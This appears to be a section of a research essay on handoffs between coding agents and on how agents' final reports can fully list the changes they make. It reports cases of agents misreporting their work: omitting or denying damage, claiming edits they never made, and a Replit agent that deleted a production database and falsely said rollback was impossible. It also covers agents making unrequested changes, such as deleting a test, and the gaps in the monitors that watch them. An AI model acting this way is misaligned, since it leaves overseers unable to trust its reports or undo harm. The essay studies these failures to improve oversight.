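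KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much an account of earlier work saves the agent that takes over. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a successor continue from the same files. The table gives the results when the successor was the same model, Qwen. An event is an action by the agent or a tool's response to it.

| What the successor received besides the files and the task | Median events | Tasks solved |
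|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 46.4% |
| The full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| A free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

An account of any kind reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59 per cent across three successor models. It had less effect on the share of tasks solved, and the gains from summaries and notes were statistically significant for only one successor.

The structured notes resembled a state-framed report, with fields for changed source files, other leftover files, the latest test, remaining uncertainty and changes that might need reversing. They worked about as well as the free-form summaries, so the study supports giving a successor some account of the work, but it doesn't support this format in particular. The successors could also inspect the files directly, but that wouldn't help them find a stray order on another server.

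*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from structure. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 52.1 per cent of 739 synthetic tasks with a structured record of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work, compared with 42.8 per cent with a prose summary. The comparison was slightly biased toward the structured record, because the researchers had to cut some summaries short and the record's writer had extra information for some tasks. On the 429 tasks without these problems, the structured record still raised the average share of requirements met by about three percentage points.

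GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9 per cent of tasks when it had the full history, and in 85.3 per cent when it had a direct statement of the expected state. That statement included some of the answers, so an ordinary report is unlikely to do as well. But the gap suggests that a successor still has trouble working out the current state from the full history.

A summary can also lose the user's restrictions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how a firm instruction to stop can become a caveat during a handoff. A model acting as auditor judged that 28.3 per cent of one set of 120 handoffs that used summaries had lost information about the state, compared with none of the 120 that passed the state on directly. In the checkout task, a successor that never received the instruction "touch nothing except cart.py" could edit other files.

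### When the history and the world disagree

Software that manages long tasks often shortens or repairs an agent's history before the next agent sees it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested what happens when the cleaned history no longer matches the environment. After an agent saved a wrong value while filling in a plan, they paused it, edited its history, and let another model continue.

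With the original history, the successor got 50 per cent of the next few entries right. This fell to 44 per cent when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value but left the wrong value in the plan. A truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised it to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a note with no useful content. Most of the gain came from the entry that the note corrected, so the successor benefited largely from being given the answer.

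A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers paused an agent after it had changed a database, then varied both whether the change was really there and whether the history contained a message of success or failure. These are the successors' success rates on the whole task, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

| Message in the history | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
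| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The successors did better when the message was true, whether it reported success or failure. A false success message presumably led them to skip a step they still needed. A false failure message led some to repeat a step. In tasks where the original change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs with the false failure message, compared with 4 per cent with the true success message.

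An unreported change, such as a second test order in the staging database, could have a similar effect. But the failure message contained an explicit claim that no data had changed, which is more misleading than an omission. Pakhomov and colleagues edited single entries in histories rather than final reports, so their results support giving accurate information about the state, but not any particular way of organizing it.

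### Would readers catch more unwanted changes?

None of these studies measured whether people catch more unwanted changes with a state-framed report than with a goal-framed one. The participants in the controlled studies were looking for wrong answers or defective code, which are failures to meet the goal. None of the handoff experiments compared a successor given only a verdict on the goal with one given a list of changes.

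Two user studies come close to testing how the framing of an agent's report affects the people who use it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) had 16 participants use two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One let users inspect and steer its actions, and the other applied its changes and then summarized them. The second version lacked all the extra features of the first, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the report. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's next action. Two of the four displays contained identical facts, organized by time in one and by their combined consequences in the other. Comparing these two displays isolates the effect of how the information is organized, but the study tested approvals before an action rather than reports afterwards.

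A similar study of final reports could give one group of readers a list of the agent's changes, a second group a short goal-framed report, and a third a goal-framed report as long as the list. Researchers would count the unwanted changes each group caught and the harmless ones it wrongly objected to, and record how long it took. Each reader should see dozens of reports, most of them on tasks with no unwanted changes, because the argument against long lists is that people stop reading them.

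## What a state-framed report would have to contain

An agent that finishes a task knows which commands it ran. To report the change set, it would also have to know what the environment was like beforehand and what each command altered, including anything the command's output didn't show. A full state-framed report has eight requirements:

1. a baseline, which records the environment before the task
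2. a way to observe changes that doesn't depend on the agent's memory
3. a boundary, which states which parts of the environment the software watched
4. attribution of each change to the agent, another process or another person
5. a statement of which changes the user requested
6. a rule for which changes matter
7. an admission of what the software couldn't observe
8. a way to undo each change

Existing tools meet some of these requirements, mostly for files.

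### A record of the starting state

A baseline makes it simple to find changes in a database. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark based on services such as Slack and Google Calendar, compares copies of each table from before and after a task. A record that appears only in the later copy is an insertion, one that appears only in the earlier copy is a deletion, and one with the same identifier but different contents is an update. In the checkout example, this comparison would reveal the stray order in the staging database.

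It would also pick up changes that nobody cares about. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) drops columns such as timestamps before comparing. The researchers ran identical actions on five copies of their environment and found that only the timestamps differed. A developer's laptop is much noisier, because browsers, updaters and backup programs alter files all day.

Copying a whole machine before every task would be slow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that avoids most of the copying. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them, so the originals serve as the baseline. This doesn't work for other companies' servers. The checkout team could copy its own staging database, but not the payment provider's records.

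### Why a list of changed files isn't enough

Some products already summarize an agent's work automatically. Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025) describes a feature that reduces the work to a line such as "32 tool calls, 3 files modified", which users can expand for details. The line helps users spot a run that did far more than they expected, but it doesn't identify the changes. For the checkout task, it might be "32 tool calls, 5 files modified", with the deleted test counted as one of the five files.

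A list of file names is more useful, if it is complete. A user of an April 2026 version of the code editor Cursor reported in a forum thread, *Code changed generated by python script is not included in summary*, that the final list left out files the agent had changed with a script. Cursor's staff called this a "known limitation" and explained that the list tracks only edits made with the agent's built-in editing tools. They suggested telling the agent to edit files directly, but couldn't promise this would always work. Anthropic describes a similar gap in Claude Code's checkpoints, which let users restore earlier versions of their files but don't track edits made through shell commands. Agents often use scripts to change many files at once, so such lists may be least complete for the largest changes.

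Software can close this gap by comparing the whole project with its baseline, whichever tool made the edits. Git does this, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, it misses files outside the project and any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. Even a perfect comparison of files would miss the database process, the stray order, and any change the agent made and then reversed. It could also miss an email to a customer, which may leave no file on the agent's machine.

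A reversed change can still matter. If the agent sets every price in the live shop to zero for a minute, runs a test, and restores the prices, they won't appear in the change set, but customers may have placed orders in that minute. A report should mention a reversed change if anyone could have acted on it before it was reversed. The software needs a log as well as a before-and-after comparison to find such changes.

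A report based only on logged requests can also list changes that never happened. In the audit from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the platform rejected 31 per cent of the terminal agent's attempts to change something. A log can miss real changes too. In one test in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the agent's command stays the same, but a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically, alters a second table. Counting operations doesn't solve the problem, because two imports can each add 200 rows and differ only in one customer's name.

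### What the software didn't watch

An agent that writes "I changed nothing else" might mean only "I changed nothing else in this folder". Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files, and in 42 per cent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm extended beyond the project, for example to system files or users' own documents. Ordinary tasks presumably cause such harm much less often, but users would want to know about these changes. Checkpoints in the coding tool Kiro don't track files outside the working directory, according to its documentation, so a report based on them would have to state that limit.

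Software can also miss changes inside its boundary. Wong and Chen tested a monitor that checks at intervals which processes are running (*ExecWeave*, 2026). It can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks, and they warn that a missing event doesn't prove that nothing happened. A report should therefore distinguish three cases for each part of the environment: the software detected a change, it monitored that part and detected none, or it didn't monitor that part. Most reports today don't distinguish the last two cases.

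Watching more of the environment takes time. On three test workloads, which mainly handled files and started processes, Wong and Chen's monitor increased the median running time by 62 to 409 per cent. The slowdown on a real task would probably be smaller, because agents spend much of their time waiting for a model.

An admission about unobserved changes should be specific. If every report ended with "Other services may have changed", users would soon ignore the sentence. "The install script contacted a server, and I don't know what it sent" would give them something to investigate. Similarly, if Claude Code has to skip some linked files when a user restores earlier files, it warns the user how many it skipped.

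### Who made each change

A comparison shows that something changed, but not who changed it. If a colleague edits price.py while the agent is working, the software may attribute both sets of edits to the agent. Even software that detects each file change as it happens may not identify which process made it. Wong and Chen's basic monitor has this limitation.

They also tried to link an agent's commands to processes. Their software looks for processes that match a command and started within about three seconds of it. If exactly one matches, the software records a probable link. If several match, it records none, because a wrong guess could attribute one agent's work to another. The method can still fail if the monitor missed the real process and recorded a similar one.

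Attribution is easier when the agent's changes pass through software that can label them. The method in *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) diverts an agent's database writes to a separate table and tags each one with the session and operation. The checkout team could do this with its staging database, but only because it controls that database.

Some changes take effect after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that sets up an hourly job and then exits. The computer's scheduler runs the job an hour later, so a monitor that follows only the agent's own processes can't link the job to the agent. The researchers' tool labels the files an agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs them. In a case study, it traced the job's actions back to the conversation that had caused them. It slowed three ordinary tasks by at most 8 per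 cent, but the researchers haven't measured how often its labels are wrong. The agent writes its final report before the job runs, so the report should list the job and what it will do.

### Which changes the user asked for, and which matter

A frame condition would settle which changes the user allowed, but few users will write one, let alone a full list of permitted writes like SABench's. So someone has to interpret the request. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges what agents changed in users' apps. Under those instructions, only the user's own words can add to the task, so an instruction in someone else's email doesn't count, even if the user told the agent to read that email.

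This rule would work well in reports, because users can easily check a claim about their own words. But "Make the checkout test pass" doesn't request any particular edit, so the report also has to identify which changes were necessary for the result. The agent may wrongly describe the library upgrade as part of the fix. When there is a test, software can check this by reversing one change at a time and running the test again. If the test fails without the edit to price.py, that edit was necessary. However, if either of two changes would have been enough on its own, both will look unnecessary.

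The agent could use fixed rules to decide which changes matter. *No Task Fails Every Time* sorts unauthorized changes into three levels of severity. Recoverable changes to minor data are low, damage to the state of a workflow is medium, and anything destructive or visible to outsiders, such as a deleted record or an external email, is high. Unclassified changes count as medium. An agent following such rules couldn't leave out the deleted test just because it considered the test unimportant. The rules will sometimes be wrong, for example by rating the deletion of a temporary file as high, but they would at least put the more serious changes first, where busy readers are most likely to see them.

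### Whether the user can undo it

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes. The examples here apply those classes to the checkout task.

| Class | Can anyone restore the old state? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changed | Reading cart.py |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | Editing cart.py |
| Compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Upgrading the library, if reinstalling the old version leaves a few files behind |
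| Hard to recover | Only with outside help or open-ended effort | Creating the stray order, if only the staging team can delete it |
| Irreversible | No | Sending a confirmation email, if the stray order triggered one |

The old state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever is undoing the change has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the new state or acted on it. A backup can meet the first condition, but it can't undo the fact that a customer has read an email.

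An undo instruction can also go out of date. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the original file erased both edits. A procedure that merged the file versions kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

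Some changes can be undone for only a few minutes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, explain that by default the database ClickHouse lets users recover a deleted table for 480 seconds. A report that the user reads after that would come too late. They also describe a 2025 incident in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The platform's own rollback then restored the data. Users should therefore check an agent's claims about whether a change can be undone, as well as its claims about the change itself.

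For many changes, the accurate entry will be "cannot be undone automatically". The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that even fewer systems can reverse effects on the outside world. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that clearly marks the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't assume they can undo everything.

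### The checkout report, rewritten

The agent's original report was "The checkout test now passes. I fixed a rounding error in cart.py." A state-framed version, with some invented details, might be:

> The checkout test passes. I edited cart.py and price.py for the fix. Without being asked, I also upgraded the payments library, deleted the refund test, and raised the payment timeout from 10 to 30 seconds. I left a database process on this machine and order 1182 in shared staging. To undo these changes, you can restore any project file from git, reinstall the old library version, and stop the process, but only the staging team can delete the order. I checked project files, installed libraries, processes, and staging orders. I did not check sent messages or other services.

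| | Original | State-framed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 words | 83 words |
| Changes needed for the fix | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Side effects | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Change coverage | 14% | 100% |

The new report is about seven times as long and would take about 18 seconds longer to read at 240 words a minute. A bare list of the seven changes takes 27 words, so most of the extra length is details, undo instructions and the limits of what the software checked. A user in a hurry could stop after the fourth line and still know about every change.

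The report doesn't attribute the changes because nobody else was working on the project in this example. If a colleague had edited price.py at the same time, the report would need another line identifying who made which changes.

### Grouping hundreds of files

Suppose the library upgrade replaced 400 files. A report that listed each file separately would have 406 entries, including one for the deleted test.

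This also makes change coverage easy to manipulate. If each file counts as a change, the agent's original report covers 1/406, or 0.2 per cent. A report that mentioned only the library upgrade would cover 400/406, or 98.5 per cent, while leaving out the fix, the deleted test and everything else. A coverage figure therefore means little unless someone has defined the groups beforehand.

Software can group changes by their immediate cause, such as listing everything one install command changed as a single entry. This requires no knowledge of the goal, but a group can hide an unexpected change. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a project with a malicious dependency whose build script alters the user's command-line settings. If the report listed only "built the project", the user wouldn't learn about the altered settings.

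Grouping by purpose is often more useful. For example, if the new library responds more slowly, the upgrade and the longer payment timeout belong together. But this grouping requires deciding why the agent made each change, and a state-framed report was supposed to avoid that judgment about the goal. An agent might put the deleted test under "Updated the checkout tests", much as the agent in Transluce's case reported its work under "Integration Tests Converted".

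Agents and people also group changes differently. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) combined each of 800 series of changes from ten Python projects into a single patch and asked coding agents to divide it up again. The results were scored against the developers' original groups, with random grouping scoring about 0 and identical grouping scoring 1. The best of four setups, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, scored 0.46. Developers can reasonably divide the same work in several ways, so this score doesn't mean that most of its groups were wrong.

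Sorting by file wouldn't reproduce the developers' groups either. About 60 per cent of the original commits changed more than one file, and in 35 per cent of the series at least one file contained changes from different commits. Broad labels can be misleading too. *Atomizer* (2026) gives the example of an automated agent that might combine a corrected variable type with a corrected function name because both are "fixes", although they solve different problems.

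A sensible compromise would be to group changes by command or package but always list deletions, sent messages and changes outside the project individually. The library's 400 files would then take up one line, and the deleted test would still be listed on its own line.

### If the agent writes everything

Companies could ask agents for state-framed reports without building new software. The agent knows the request and can explain why it edited price.py. It can also report a message it sent through an unmonitored service.

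An agent may stop before it writes a report. Kaya and colleagues gave small open models database tasks with hidden hazards and compared each database before and after the task. Of the 739 trials in which the main models caused damage, 149 (20 per cent) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of those, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its allowed turns.

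Of the 616 reports agents wrote, at least 26 (4 per cent) missed or denied the change, even though a report only had to name one changed object to pass. An agent that damaged five tables and mentioned one would have passed. Larger models would probably do better, but Kaya and colleagues' advice to compare the states instead of relying on the report would still be sensible.

An agent can also report changes it never made. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

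### If software writes everything

A list that software produces doesn't depend on the agent's memory, and it exists even if the agent stops halfway. But it can't explain why the payment timeout changed, and it could easily run to 406 entries. It also covers only what the software can detect in the environment, as Cursor's list of files shows.

The software's records can have gaps that nobody notices. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software running the agent wrote the record. One widely used framework, SWE-agent, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had refused those calls, so they presumably changed nothing, but a reader would not have known they were missing.

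Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the framework and compared the two. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations they had deliberately made to the framework's records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. For important tasks, a second source is probably more useful than a longer report from the first.

### If software lists the changes and the agent explains them

Zhong and colleagues tested part of this arrangement. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as deleting source files while checking code for errors. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, which showed it a list of file changes after each command, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

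In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script deleted the folder containing the project's source code, and the agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. An accurate list can therefore come with an explanation that makes serious damage seem routine. The user could still have rejected the changes, because YoloFS hadn't yet applied them to the original files. A missing folder was much easier to notice here than it would be in a large project, because these projects had at most 41 lines of code.

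Pull requests already divide the work this way, since software produces the diff and the agent writes the description. Gong and colleagues found that the share of descriptions strongly inconsistent with the code ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. An accurate diff evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate description, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to account for every change.

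*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) suggests a way to require this. Its software issues a receipt for each tool call, then checks whether the agent's text cites receipts that don't exist or leaves out any that do. The receipts cover calls rather than changes, but a state-framed report could apply the same check to changes. If the agent didn't explain a change, the user would see "Deleted the refund test: no explanation given". The agent could add entries, such as a message it sent through an unmonitored service, but it couldn't remove any.
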